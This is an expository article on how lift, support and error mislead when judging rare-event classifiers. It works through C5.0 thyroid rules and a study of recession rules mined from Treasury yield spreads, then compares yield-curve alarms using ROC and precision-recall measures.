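# Lift, Support and Error as Measures of Rare-Event Classifiers

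## What lift, support and error measure

A binary classifier is a rule or model that sorts observations into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease, or months inside and outside a recession. Often the class it is built to detect is far smaller than the other. Members of that class are called events, and their share of all observations is the base rate. Recessions, tornadoes, suicides and many cancers have low base rates in the data that forecasters and doctors use.

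Analysts often report lift, support and error alongside a classification rule. Lift is the event's rate among the observations that meet the rule's condition, divided by the base rate, so a lift of 4 means the event is four times as common there as in the data as a whole. Support is the share of all observations that meet the condition. Error is the share of all observations that the rule classifies wrongly. All three are easy to compute, but they are also easy to misread when events are rare. For example, a rule can have a lift of 10 and an error of 5% and still miss nine events out of ten.

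### The two-by-two table

A rule joins a condition to a prediction. For example, a rule might predict that a patient has a disease if a blood test is above some value. A rule that predicts the event raises an alarm on every observation that meets its condition. Comparing the alarms with the outcomes gives four counts, which statisticians lay out in a two-by-two table.

| | Event occurs | No event | Total |
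|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | a (hits) | b (false alarms) | a + b |
| No alarm | c (misses) | d (correct silences) | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

Every other figure is a ratio of these counts.

| Figure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (a + c) / n | share of all observations in which the event occurs |
| Support | (a + b) / n | share of all observations that meet the condition, and so get an alarm |
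| Precision | a / (a + b) | share of alarms that are right |
| Recall | a / (a + c) | share of events that get an alarm |
| False alarm rate | b / (b + d) | share of non-events that get an alarm |
| Lift | precision / base rate | how many times more common the event is among alarms than overall |
| Rule error | b / (a + b) | share of alarms that are wrong |
| Overall error | (b + c) / n | share of all observations classified wrongly |

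Doctors call the base rate "prevalence" and precision "positive predictive value". Recall is also called "hit rate" or "sensitivity". Many models produce a score instead of an alarm, and the analyst chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. ROC and precision-recall curves plot some of these ratios as the threshold changes.

People often confuse the false alarm rate, b/(b + d), with the rule error, b/(a + b), because they have the same numerator. When events are rare, non-events far outnumber alarms, so a rule can have a false alarm rate of a few per cent even though most of its alarms are false.

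"Support" has more than one definition, and the choice changes the calculation. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, defined it as the share of records that satisfy both the condition and the outcome, a / n. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, uses it for the share that satisfy the condition, whether or not they satisfy the outcome, (a + b) / n, as does the table above. The *tidyrules vignette*, which documents an R package, uses it for the number of observations a rule covers. A column headed "support" could hold any of these, though a value above 1 must be a count.

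"Error" is also ambiguous. Deng defines a rule's error as the number of observations it misclassifies divided by the number that meet its condition (the rule error). Software that evaluates a whole classifier usually divides by all observations instead (the overall error). Misses count towards the overall error but not towards the error of a rule that predicts the event. If the data contain 50 events, a rule that raises one correct alarm and misses the other 49 has a rule error of zero.

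### How the figures are tied together

Lift is precision over base rate, so precision equals lift × base rate. Every alarm is either right or wrong, and therefore, for a rule that predicts the event,

rule error = 1 − lift × base rate.

Recall takes one more step. The hits make up a share of all observations equal to support × precision, and the events make up a share equal to the base rate. Recall is the ratio of hits to events, which is support × precision / base rate, and precision over base rate is the lift. So

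recall = support × lift.

Recall is lift multiplied by support. Lift is therefore also recall divided by support, so with a lift of 6, an event is six times as likely to get an alarm as an observation drawn at random.

Both identities limit lift. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 / base rate, the lift ceiling of the dataset. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 / support. For example, a rule that raises alarms on a fifth of all observations cannot have a lift above 5.

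Lifts from different settings are hard to compare. Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, give the example of two rules that both have a lift of 1.95. One rule's condition holds in half of the records, which caps its lift at 2, so 1.95 is close to the maximum. The other's condition holds in a tenth of the records, which caps its lift at 10, so 1.95 is a poor result. McNicholas, Murphy and O'Regan (2008), in *Standardising the lift of an association rule*, proposed rescaling each lift so that its lowest possible value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If the lowest possible lift is zero for both rules, they score 0.975 and 0.195.

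Standardising lift is of limited help with rare events. With a lower limit of zero, the standardised lift is the raw lift multiplied by the base rate or the support, whichever is larger. Lift × base rate is precision and lift × support is recall, so the standardised lift is the larger of precision and recall. A rule that raises five alarms, all correct, gets a perfect score even if it misses 45 other events.

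The printed lift, support and error determine recall if support is the share of observations that meet the rule's condition and error is the rule error. The base rate is then (1 − rule error) / lift, and recall is support × lift. If the printed support is instead the joint share a / n, support × lift gives recall × precision, which is half the true recall for a rule with 50% precision. The three figures do not determine n, the number of observations, so a reader cannot tell whether a lift of 10 rests on five hits or five thousand.

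A policy of never raising an alarm misses every event, so its overall error equals the base rate. A rule that turns a of those misses into hits and adds b false alarms has a lower overall error only if a is larger than b, meaning that more than half of its alarms are right. For an event with a base rate of 1%, that requires a lift above 50.

### Two rules and fifty events

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 observations and 50 events, so the base rate is 5% and lift cannot exceed 20. Rule A raises 10 alarms, of which 5 are correct. Rule B raises 100 alarms, of which 30 are correct.

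| | Rule A | Rule B | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| False alarms | 5 | 70 | 0 |
| Misses | 45 | 20 | 50 |
| Support | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Lift | 10 | 6 | undefined |
| Rule error | 50% | 70% | undefined |
| Overall error | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| Recall | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0% |

Rule A finds 5 events where Rule B finds 30, and its overall error is the same as if it never raised an alarm, because half of its alarms are right and half are wrong. It still has the higher lift and the lower error, whichever error the analyst reports, and a reader who takes low support as a sign of a sharply targeted rule will prefer it on support too.

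Rule B produces 65 more false alarms than Rule A and 25 fewer misses, so it is better if a miss is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Overall error weights both mistakes equally, which few people looking for a rare and serious event would accept. Rule A could still be the right choice if the alarms trigger an expensive or dangerous response.

Rule A's lift is also less stable. With 10 alarms, one more or one fewer hit changes it by 2, to 12 or 8. The same difference changes Rule B's lift by only 0.2.

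### Where the figures come from

Support, and the practice of attaching such figures to rules, came from retailing. Bar codes had begun to give shops a record of every basket sold, and Agrawal and colleagues at IBM's Almaden Research Center wanted an algorithm that would find all significant rules such as "90% of the transactions with bread and butter also include milk". They called the 90% the rule's confidence, which is the same ratio as precision, and used a minimum support to discard patterns too rare to be statistically or commercially interesting.

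Joint support, a / n, can never exceed the event's base rate, so a minimum support above the base rate removes every rule that predicts the event, whatever its lift. When Shaikh and colleagues mined more than 340,000 Belgian traffic accidents, they set the minimum support at 30%, which left about 90,000 rules. That threshold suited their purpose of comparing measures, but none of the remaining rules could predict a feature present in fewer than 30% of accidents, such as an unusual type of crash.

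Confidence is high for any outcome that is common anyway. If 90% of baskets include milk, a rule that predicts milk from bread and butter with 90% confidence reveals no connection between milk and the other two. Lift corrects for this by dividing confidence by the outcome's overall frequency, which gives 1 in this example. Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1997), in *Dynamic itemset counting and implication rules for market basket data*, called this ratio "interest", but "lift" became the usual name. Analysts used it to sort through thousands of patterns in shop records well before anyone reported it for recession rules. Azevedo and Jorge, in *Comparing Rule Measures for Predictive Association Rules*, class it among the measures that analysts typically use to judge how interesting a pattern is as a description, and they tested on 17 datasets how well such measures work for prediction.

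Rule error belongs to a different line of work, in which programs learn decision trees and turn them into if-then rules. Deng's inTrees package does this for large collections of trees. It measures each rule by its frequency (the condition-only support), error and length, but not by lift. Reporting lift, support and error together, as a study of recession rules mined from Treasury yields does, combines the two traditions.

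For inTrees, Deng suggests giving each condition the most frequent class among the observations that meet it, which matters when events are rare. Of the 100 observations that meet rule B's condition, 70 don't have the event, so the package would label the rule "no event" and report an error of 30%, even though the event occurs in this group at six times the usual rate. When a rule predicts "no event", its error is the event's lift × base rate rather than one minus that product, so a rule with a low error can also have a high lift for the event.

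Deng also describes a procedure for condensing many rules into one short classifier. At each step it adds the rule with the lowest error, and a tie goes to the rule with the higher frequency. The candidates always include a default rule that predicts the most common class for everything, and the procedure stops when the default has the lowest error. Given Rule A, Rule B and the default, it would stop at once and produce a classifier that never raises an alarm, because the default's error is 5% and the others have errors of 50% and 70%. Rule B's high support would not change this, because support is used only to break ties.

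### A printed rule from C5.0

C5.0 is a program that learns decision trees and rules from data. An early edition of the *C5.0* tutorial, with output from August 1998, gives only the coverage and confidence of each rule. The *See5* tutorial, which covers a version of the program with a graphical interface, includes lift in its output from July 1999. The R documentation *C5.0 Classification Models* has output from April 2025 in the same format.

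The best-known example uses 2,772 thyroid cases from the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, each with a diagnosis of negative, primary, secondary or compensated. In a later edition of the *C5.0* tutorial, with output from 2004, the first rule begins `Rule 1: (31, lift 42.7)`. It applies to cases with no thyroid surgery, a thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) level above 6, and a thyroxine (TT4) level of 37 or less. Its last line is `-> class primary [0.970]`.

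The 31 is the number of patients who meet the condition. C5.0 adds a slash and a second number when a rule misclassifies some of them. This rule has no second number, so all 31 have primary hypothyroidism. The program prints a confidence of 0.970 instead of 1 because it applies the Laplace correction, which adds one to the number of correct cases and two to the number of cases covered: (31 + 1) / (31 + 2) = 0.970. The tutorial's table of diagnoses against predictions has 63 primary cases out of 2,772, a base rate of 2.27%. Dividing 0.970 by 0.0227 gives 42.7, the printed lift.

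The maximum lift in these data is 2,772 / 63 = 44, which the rule would have without the correction. The correction is much stronger for rules that cover very few patients. A rule that covers a single patient, correctly, gets a confidence of 2/3, which is still a lift of 29 in these data.

The second rule predicts the same diagnosis from two conditions. It covers 63 patients, 6 of them wrongly, and has a lift of 39.3. Its 57 correct cases are 90% of the 63 primary patients, compared with 49% for the first rule's 31. Ranking by lift or by rule error would therefore put the less useful of the two rules on top. The *See5* tutorial also shows the rules ordered by their contribution to predictive accuracy. In that order, the first rule, with its lift of 42.7, drops to eighth of nine, and a rule with a lift of 1.1 ranks highest. The drop makes sense because the second rule already classifies at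 least 25 of the first rule's 31 patients correctly.

The rule with a lift of 1.1 is accurate, making 2 mistakes in 2,225 patients. Its lift is low because C5.0 computes lift for whichever class a rule predicts, and this rule predicts "negative", the diagnosis of 2,553 of the 2,772 patients. The highest possible lift for that class is about 1.09, which the program rounds to 1.1. The *tidyrules vignette* has a similar case from a standard dataset of 150 irises, where a rule that identifies all 50 flowers of one species without a mistake has a lift of 2.9 because the species makes up a third of the data.

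The tutorial's overall error is just as hard to interpret without the counts. The decision tree behind these rules misclassifies 7 of the 2,772 patients, or 0.3%. It classifies both patients with secondary hypothyroidism as negative, so its recall for that diagnosis is zero, but these two mistakes add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its error.

C5.0 computes the lift and confidence beside each rule from the same cases it used to learn the rule. This does little harm in the thyroid example, because the tree's overall error is only 0.4% on 1,000 new patients. The 1998 edition of the tutorial includes a tree that did much worse on new cases. It predicts a fault called banding at a printing plant in Tennessee. Its error was 5.8% on the 138 print jobs that C5.0 learned from and 24% on 100 new ones, compared with 37% for a classifier that always predicts "no band".

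## Recession rules mined from Treasury yields

The US government borrows by selling Treasury securities, which mature in anywhere from a few weeks to 30 years. Investors usually want a higher yield for lending over a longer period, so the yield curve, which plots yield against maturity, tends to slope upwards. The difference between two yields on the curve is a term spread. Before many recessions, the curve has flattened or inverted, meaning that short-term yields have risen above long-term ones, so economists use term spreads to forecast recessions.

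Cadahia Delgado, Congregado and colleagues (2022), in *The Yield Curve as a Recession Leading Indicator*, used yield spreads to extract rules, each with a lift, a support and an error. They took monthly yields for nine maturities, from three months to 20 years, and calculated the difference between every pair, which gives 36 spreads. The event is a month of recession. They describe no lag between the yields and the event, so the rules appear to classify each month by its own yields, although the study presents the yield curve as a leading indicator.

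The training data cover the 360 months from 1970 to 1999, 16% of them in five recessions. The test data cover 251 months from 2000 to 2020, 14% of them in three recessions. The study used two models that combine many decision trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random samples of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The random forest had a precision of 52% and a recall of 25%, and the boosted model had a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%. If the study rounded these percentages down, they fit a test set with 35 recession months, in which the random forest would have raised 17 alarms, 9 of them correct, and the boosted model 28, all correct.

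To see what the boosted model had learned, they applied Deng's inTrees method, which turns every path through a tree, from the first split to a final leaf, into the condition of a rule. This produced 359 rules. They sorted the rules once by support and once by lift, and from the top of each list they printed five that use the spreads most important to the model.

### Rules that cover almost every month

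The five rules with high support each have a single condition. In the table, a spread is the first yield minus the second, in percentage points. The last column is the lift multiplied by 13.9%, the share of test months that were in recession.

| Condition | Support | Lift | Printed error | Lift × 13.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-month − 6-month ≤ 0.19 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 0.142 |
| 5-year − 10-year ≤ 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.117 |
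| 2-year − 5-year ≤ 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.132 |
| 3-year − 3-month > 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 3-year − 7-year ≤ −0.1 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.082 |

The study does not print which class each rule predicts, but it can be inferred from the errors. If the first rule predicted a recession, it would be wrong in about 86% of the months it covers. Its error is 14%, so it must predict "no recession". The error of such a rule equals lift × base rate, and the printed errors are close to this product in four of the five rows. For the rule on the 3-year and 7-year yields, the product is 0.082 but the printed error is 0.09. Using the training period's base rate of 15.8% gives 0.093, which rounds to the printed error, so the list probably mixes figures from the two periods.

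The rule on the 3-month and 6-month yields covers 95% of the 251 test months with an error of 14%. These rounded figures imply that it covers 238 or 239 months, 34 of which were recession months. The test period had only 35 recession months, so the rule predicts "no recession" in all but one of them. Predicting "no recession" every month would have given a slightly lower error of 13.9%.

Cadahia Delgado and colleagues dismiss these five rules as simplistic and inaccurate. The rules are useless as alarms, but some become informative when reversed. The condition on the 3-year and 7-year yields holds when the 7-year yield is at least 0.1 points higher, which is the normal slope. It covers 74% of months and, with a lift of 0.59, 44% of recession months (0.74 × 0.59). The other 56% of recession months fall in the 26% of months when this part of the curve was flat or inverted. An alarm on those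 months would have a lift of 0.56 / 0.26 = 2.2 and a precision of about a third. It would catch more than half of all recession months, well over the share caught by any rule in the list sorted by lift.

### Rules that are never wrong

The five rules with the highest lifts combine two or three conditions, and all of them predict a recession.

| Condition | Support | Lift | Error | Recall (support × lift) |
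|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year − 6-month ≤ −0.145 and 20-year − 3-month > 0.79 | 0.01 | 7.17 | 0 | 7% |
| 2-year − 3-year ≤ −0.12 and 5-year − 10-year ≤ 0.04 and 3-month − 6-month > 0.01 | 0.03 | 6.32 | 0 | 19% |
| 1-year − 2-year > −0.585 and 2-year − 6-month > 1.02 | 0.04 | 6.32 | 0 | 25% |
| 5-year − 10-year > 0.12 and 5-year − 20-year ≤ 0.43 and 20-year − 6-month > −0.66 | 0.04 | 6.32 | 0 | 25% |
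| 3-year − 3-month > 0.45 and 5-year − 20-year > 0.22 and 5-year − 3-month ≤ 1.32 | 0.04 | 6.32 | 0 | 25% |

The study does not include the recall column. According to Cadahia Delgado and colleagues, the rule with a lift of 7.17 held in the 2008 recession, and the rule with a support of 0.03 held in 1990, 1991, 2001 and 2008. This section calls them the 2008 rule and the three-recession rule. The study lists 1970, 1974, 1980, 1981 and 1982 for each of the other three rules, and it does not list the 2020 recession for any of the five.

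A rule with zero error has the highest lift its data allow, which is one divided by the base rate. Lifts of 7.17 and 6.32 imply base rates of 13.9% and 15.8%, which are the recession shares of the test period (2000–2020) and the training period (1970–1999). All five rules therefore reach the maximum lift, and the 2008 rule ranks first only because recessions took up a smaller share of the test period. The maximum is higher, at 11.7, in the data of *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026), where 36 of 420 months were in recession.

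### Counting the recession months

The match can be checked against the official dates. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation, identifies the months in which economic activity peaked before each US recession and then reached its trough. It counts a recession as running from the month after the peak through the month of the trough.

| Peak | Trough | Recession months in the data |
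|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | November 1970 | 11 |
| November 1973 | March 1975 | 16 |
| January 1980 | July 1980 | 6 |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | 16 |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | 8 |
| **Training period, 360 months** | | **57** |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 |
| December 2007 | June 2009 | 18 |
| February 2020 | none announced when the study was submitted | 9 (March to November 2020) |
| **Test period, 251 months** | | **35** |

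Dividing 360 by 57 gives 6.32, and dividing 251 by 35 gives 7.17. The count of 35 recession months assumes that the 2020 recession was still going on in November 2020, when a 251-month test set starting in January 2000 ends.

These counts are a reconstruction, because Cadahia Delgado and colleagues do not print them. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis offers three versions of the recession series in *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States*. Only the version that follows the NBER's convention, leaving out the peak month and including the trough, produces both printed lifts. Including both months gives ceilings of 5.90 and 6.61, and including the peak but not the trough gives 6.43 and 6.97. The study is inconsistent about its dates. One passage ends the test period in January 2020, which would leave two recessions and a ceiling of 9.27. Another gives 601 observations for a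 span of 623 months, while the training and test sets add up to 611.

The journal received the study on 15 April 2021. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement July 19, 2021* (2021) later dated the trough to April 2020. The recession had therefore lasted two months, the shortest on record, and May 2020 was the first month of the expansion. When the journal accepted the study in January 2022, the reported lift was still 7.17.

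If the 2020 recession is counted as two months instead of nine, the test period has 28 recession months, a base rate of 11.2% and a maximum lift of 8.96. The 2008 rule's lift would rise by a quarter, though the rule and the months it covers would be the same.

The new label could also change the boosted model's scores. The model missed seven of the 35 months that the study counted as recession, and the study wrongly counted seven months, from May to November 2020. The study does not list the months the model missed. If they are the seven wrongly counted months, the model made no mistakes in the test period. If the model instead raised alarms in all seven wrongly counted months, seven of its 28 hits become false alarms, and its precision and recall are both 75%.

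Delays of this kind are normal. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the committee announced the troughs of the six recessions since 1980 between 8 and 21 months after they occurred. It has not changed an announced date since its creation in 1978, so the risk is limited to months it has not yet classified. In June 2020 it announced the February 2020 peak, which made March 2020 a recession month, but by April 2021 it had still not classified any later month. Ending the test in March 2020 would have avoided the problem.

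### Which months the support covers

Recall equals support × lift only if both are calculated over the same months, and Cadahia Delgado and colleagues do not state which months they used for each figure. The printed figures for the three-recession rule conflict. Its lift of 6.32 comes from the training period, where a support of 0.03 means at least nine months, but the only recession before 2000 that they name for this rule, that of 1990–91, lasted eight months. The support would fit if they had calculated it over all 611 months, where 0.03 means 16 to 21 months.

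The recalls are similar whether support is measured over one period or over both together. For the three-recession rule, support over both periods corresponds to 16 to 21 of the 92 recession months, or 17% to 23%, close to the 19% in the table. For the 2008 rule, a support of 0.01 corresponds to two or three of the 35 recession months in the test period, or 6% to 9%. Over both periods, it corresponds to four to nine of the 92, or 4% to 10%.

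The choice of period matters more for the error of zero. Every leaf of a boosted tree contains at least one of the months the tree learned from, so if the trees learned only from 1970–1999, some months before 2000 met the condition of the 2008 rule. No recession before 2000 is listed for this rule, so unless the list of years is incomplete, those earlier months were false alarms. In that case, the rule has an error of zero only because its error was measured on 2000–2020.

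### The case for low support

Cadahia Delgado and colleagues expected their best rules to cover few months. Because a recession is a rare event, they argue, "support for recession identification should be a small percentage". If a rule raised alarms in half of all months, most of its alarms would be false. They mention that policies responding to the model's mistakes could cause inflation, as might happen if a government stimulated an economy that wasn't in recession.

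The argument is sound for the upper end, but it doesn't justify a support of 1%. An alarm that found every recession month and nothing else would have a support equal to the base rate, which is 14% in the test period. Any rule with less support must miss some recession months. Even if it is always right, a rule with a support of 1% can find at most 7% of them, and one with a support of 4% at most about a quarter.

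The rules are easier to defend as a set. Recessions differ, and several narrow rules that each recognise one type could together find most of them. The boosted model works in roughly this way, and it found 80% of the test months labelled as recession. The years listed for the five rules cover every recession from 1970 to 2009. However, the study reports figures only for single rules, and judging the set requires its combined recall and combined false alarms, which depend on how much the rules overlap.

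Some simpler criteria in the study also identify more recession months than any of the five rules with an error of zero. Cadahia Delgado and colleagues began by dividing the values of each spread into tenths and calculating the lift of each tenth. The highest tenth of the 5-year minus 10-year spread has a lift of 2.95 and holds about a tenth of all months, so it contains about 30% of the recession months. Its precision is only about 44%, and whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

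### Lift and error in words

The study describes the 2008 rule as giving "over seven times more probability of economic recession" than "the complementary conditions", meaning the months that do not meet the rule's condition. Lift, which the preprint by Cadahia Delgado and colleagues gives as P(A∩B) / (P(A)P(B)), instead compares the probability of recession in the months that meet the condition with the probability in all months.

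Suppose the 2008 rule covers three test months, all in recession. Of the other 248 months, 32 (12.9%) were in recession, so recession was 7.75 times as common in the covered months as in the rest. The lift, which compares the covered months with all test months, is 7.17. The two ratios are close because the rule covers so few of the recession months that excluding them hardly changes the recession rate. The difference is much larger for a rule with high recall. In the earlier example with 50 events, Rule B has a lift of 6, but an event is 13.5 times as common among its alarms as among the other observations.

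The verbal version also changes the rule's threshold. It describes the 20-year minus 3-month spread as "greater than the average value", which is 1.93 points, but the rule requires only a spread above 0.79. Cadahia Delgado and colleagues turned the numbers into words by replacing each threshold with the nearest of the spread's minimum, mean and maximum. A reader who followed the verbal version would miss every month in which the spread was between 0.79 and 1.93.

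The paper defines a rule's error as "the number of correctly classified instances within a rule condition", which is the opposite of the definition in Deng's method. Under the paper's definition, a rule with an error of zero would never be right, and the rules with the highest lifts would be the worst in the study. The reported errors only make sense as the share of instances classified wrongly. The paper also gives the highest support as "0.95%" of observations, but the 0.95 in its table means 95%.

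### Three months or one recession

A precision of 100% from two or three months is weak evidence, as an exact confidence interval shows. The interval gives the range of true precisions compatible with the counts. When every alarm has been right, its upper end is 100%. The lower end of a 95% interval is the precision p at which a run of correct alarms that long would happen 2.5% of the time. For three alarms, solving p³ = 0.025 gives a lower end of 29%.

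The calculation treats each month as an independent test of the rule, but months in the same recession are not independent. Yields and the state of the economy change slowly, so a rule that is right in one month of 2008 is likely to be right in the next. The 2008 rule has identified one recession. If we count recessions instead of months, it has been right in one case out of one, and the interval for its precision runs from 2.5% to 100%.

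| Evidence | Right alarms | 95% interval for precision | 95% interval for lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 rule, as three months | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 2.1 to 7.17 |
| 2008 rule, as two months | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% | 1.1 to 7.17 |
| 2008 rule, as one recession | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 0.18 to 7.17 |
| Three-recession rule, as three recessions | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 1.8 to 6.32 |

A lift of 0.18 would mean that recessions are much rarer than usual when the condition holds, so one recession cannot show that the 2008 rule is better than chance. The three-recession rule has much stronger evidence, because it was right in 1990–91, 2001 and 2008, but sorting by lift wrongly ranks it below the 2008 rule because its printed lift is lower.

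The study's dataset is also smaller when counted in recessions instead of months. Its 611 months contain only eight recessions, five for training and three for testing. The models could choose among 36 spreads and any number of thresholds to separate the five training recessions from the months around them.

### The best of 359

The intervals above assume that someone chose the rule before seeing how well it performed. Cadahia Delgado and colleagues chose theirs by ranking 359 rules by lift, and the top of such a ranking includes rules that did well by chance as well as the best ones.

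Luck alone can give a rule a perfect score. Suppose a rule has no connection with the economy and covers three consecutive test months chosen at random. Of the 249 such stretches, 29 lie entirely inside one of the three recessions as the study labelled them, so the rule has a 12% chance of an error of zero and a lift of 7.17. Out of 359 such rules, about 42 would have a perfect score. If each rule instead covered three months scattered at random, the chance would be 0.25%, and about one of the 359 rules would be perfect. Real rules are somewhere in between, since months with similar yields are often adjacent.

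Rules taken from a trained model should do better than random ones, and many of the 359 overlap, so there are fewer than 359 separate chances for a rule to score well by luck. But the trees had already tried many spreads and thresholds before producing these rules. The test period also offers less protection than it seems to, because the 2008 rule's lift comes from the test months, and sorting the rules by their scores on those months makes the months part of the selection.

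Deng recommends dropping rules below a minimum frequency, such as 0.01, to avoid overfitting, or fitting chance patterns that will not recur. The 2008 rule has a support of 0.01, right at that threshold. In a dataset of 251 months, 1% is only two and a half months, so the threshold gives hardly any protection against overfitting. Other methods keep rare rules but shrink their lifts towards 1, as drug regulators do with side-effect reports.

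*Yield Spread Selection in Predicting Recession Probabilities* (Choi, Ge and colleagues, 2021) tested how this kind of selection affects forecasts, using nearly the same data. From the same nine maturities, an algorithm picked the best pair, and the weight on each yield, for forecasting recessions between three and 24 months ahead. It learned from 1961–1995 and was tested on the years from 1996 to July 2020. Economists usually use the plain difference between the 10-year and three-month yields. The algorithm nearly always chose another pair, and its choices fitted the training period better. In the test period, however, its forecasts were worse than those of the plain spread at every horizon up to 18 months, equally good at 21 months and slightly better at 24.

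For forecasts three months ahead, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking, fell from 0.90 in the training period to 0.53 in the test period. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to estimation error, because there are too few recessions to estimate the extra choices reliably. They also note that Puglia and Tucker (2020) found that the advantage of machine learning in recession forecasting disappeared under a stricter form of cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on data held back from its training. A rule with three conditions on 36 spreads involves even more choices than a single pair of yields.

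Researchers who search widely enough often find classifiers with perfect records. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) reports 137,457 classifiers that identify every US recession from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, Michaillat (2025) built 95,832 indicators from unemployment and job vacancies, 1,028 of which gave a perfect classifier for 1929–2025. Because these classifiers all have the same score on past data, the score cannot be used to choose among them.

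Michaillat tested the methods for choosing classifiers. His algorithm cuts the historical data at several dates. At each cut, 34 selection methods pick classifiers using only the earlier data, and the algorithm scores the picks on the next episode. The method with the best average score is then used to choose classifiers for the future. The methods that picked the classifiers with the earliest first warnings did worst, so an attractive quality in past data can be a poor guide to future performance. The classifier the procedure used from 1995 to 2022 had been perfect on all the data up to then, but it wrongly classified the 2023–2024 labour market slowdown as a recession.

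### A test on later recessions

A proper test would keep the published rules and their thresholds unchanged and apply them to months that played no part in the selection. It would have to follow all five rules, because reporting only those that turn out well would bring back the selection problem. It would count a run of consecutive alarms as one alarm, and a recession as one event however long it lasts. It would leave out the most recent months until the NBER had classified them.

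No such test is possible yet, because there has been no later recession. The NBER's list of recessions still ends in April 2020, and according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026. The months since November 2020 can still reveal false alarms, especially the slowdown of 2023–2024, when many detection rules signaled a recession. If one of the five rules raised an alarm then, its error would no longer be zero.

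If a rule were fixed in advance, a few recessions would be enough to show that it beats chance. A rule that raised alarms at random would be right about 14% of the time, and right twice in a row about 2% of the time, so two separate correct alarms would be enough at the 2.5% level. A common correction for choosing among 359 rules divides the 2.5% by 359, which raises the number of correct alarms needed to five. The main advantage of testing a rule on new data is that it avoids this correction.

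Showing that a rule is reliable takes much longer. Six separate alarms, all correct, would raise the lower end of the interval for precision to 54%. Between 1945 and 2020 the average time from one peak to the next was 75 months, so even a rule that caught every recession would need more than 37 years to give six correct alarms.

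## The yield curve and the Sahm rule as recession alarms

The mined rules combined up to three conditions on 36 spreads, but most forecasters who watch the yield curve look at a single spread, often the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield, and treat an inversion as a recession alarm. Another common alarm, the Sahm rule, uses only the unemployment rate. Both are simple enough to test on decades of data. Both gave a warning between 2022 and 2024, but the official chronology shows no recession after either warning.

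### One spread at five thresholds

Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, used the ten-year minus three-month spread for each working day from January 1962 to November 2021. They count a day as an event if a recession will begin within the next 12 months. They adjusted every month to 22 days, which gives 15,818 days, of which 2,104 are events, a base rate of 13.3%.

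The rule raises an alarm when the spread, in percentage points, is at or below a threshold. Lahiri and Yang give the counts for five thresholds, and the support and lift in the table follow from those counts.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Support | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048 | 604 | 1,056 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 4.8 |
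| 0.15 | 1,237 | 853 | 867 | 13% | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 4.4 |
| 0.50 | 1,677 | 1,980 | 427 | 23% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.4 |
| 0.91 | 1,939 | 3,425 | 165 | 34% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2.7 |
| 2.91 | 2,104 | 11,612 | 0 | 87% | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

Raising the threshold catches more event days but lowers the lift. At a threshold of 0.91 points, the alarm is on for 34% of days, or about 20 of the 60 years. A rule with that much support cannot have a lift above 2.9, so its lift of 2.7 is close to the maximum even though 64% of its alarms are false.

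A ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting recall against the false alarm rate, with one point per threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen event day has a lower spread than a randomly chosen non-event day. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it is the average precision as recall runs from 0 to 1. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, compared with 0.5 for a ROC curve.

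Lahiri and Yang calculated the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves for the full sample and for five shorter periods, all starting in 1962. The ROC areas run from 0.866 to 0.913. The precision-recall areas run from 0.502 to 0.600, against a baseline of at most 0.161. For the full sample, the spread's ROC area of 0.913 looks excellent, while its precision-recall area of 0.585 looks middling.

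### From the false alarm rate to precision

The two curves share recall, so they differ only in how they count false alarms. The number of false alarms, as a share of all observations, can be written in two ways. It is the false alarm rate times the share of non-events, and it is also the rule error (one minus precision) times support. Setting these equal gives

false alarm rate = (1 − precision) × support / (1 − base rate).

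Support is recall × base rate / precision, so

false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate).

At the threshold of 0.91, the false alarm rate is 0.92 × (0.64 / 0.36) × (0.133 / 0.867) = 0.25, which matches the table. The last factor, the ratio of event days to other days, is about 0.15, which is why a rule that is wrong in 64% of its alarms can have a false alarm rate of only 25%.

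Solving for precision gives

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

With the same recall of 0.92 and false alarm rate of 0.25, precision would be under 4% at a base rate of 1% and 79% at a base rate of 50%. The point on the ROC curve is the same in all three cases.

### Which curve suits rare events

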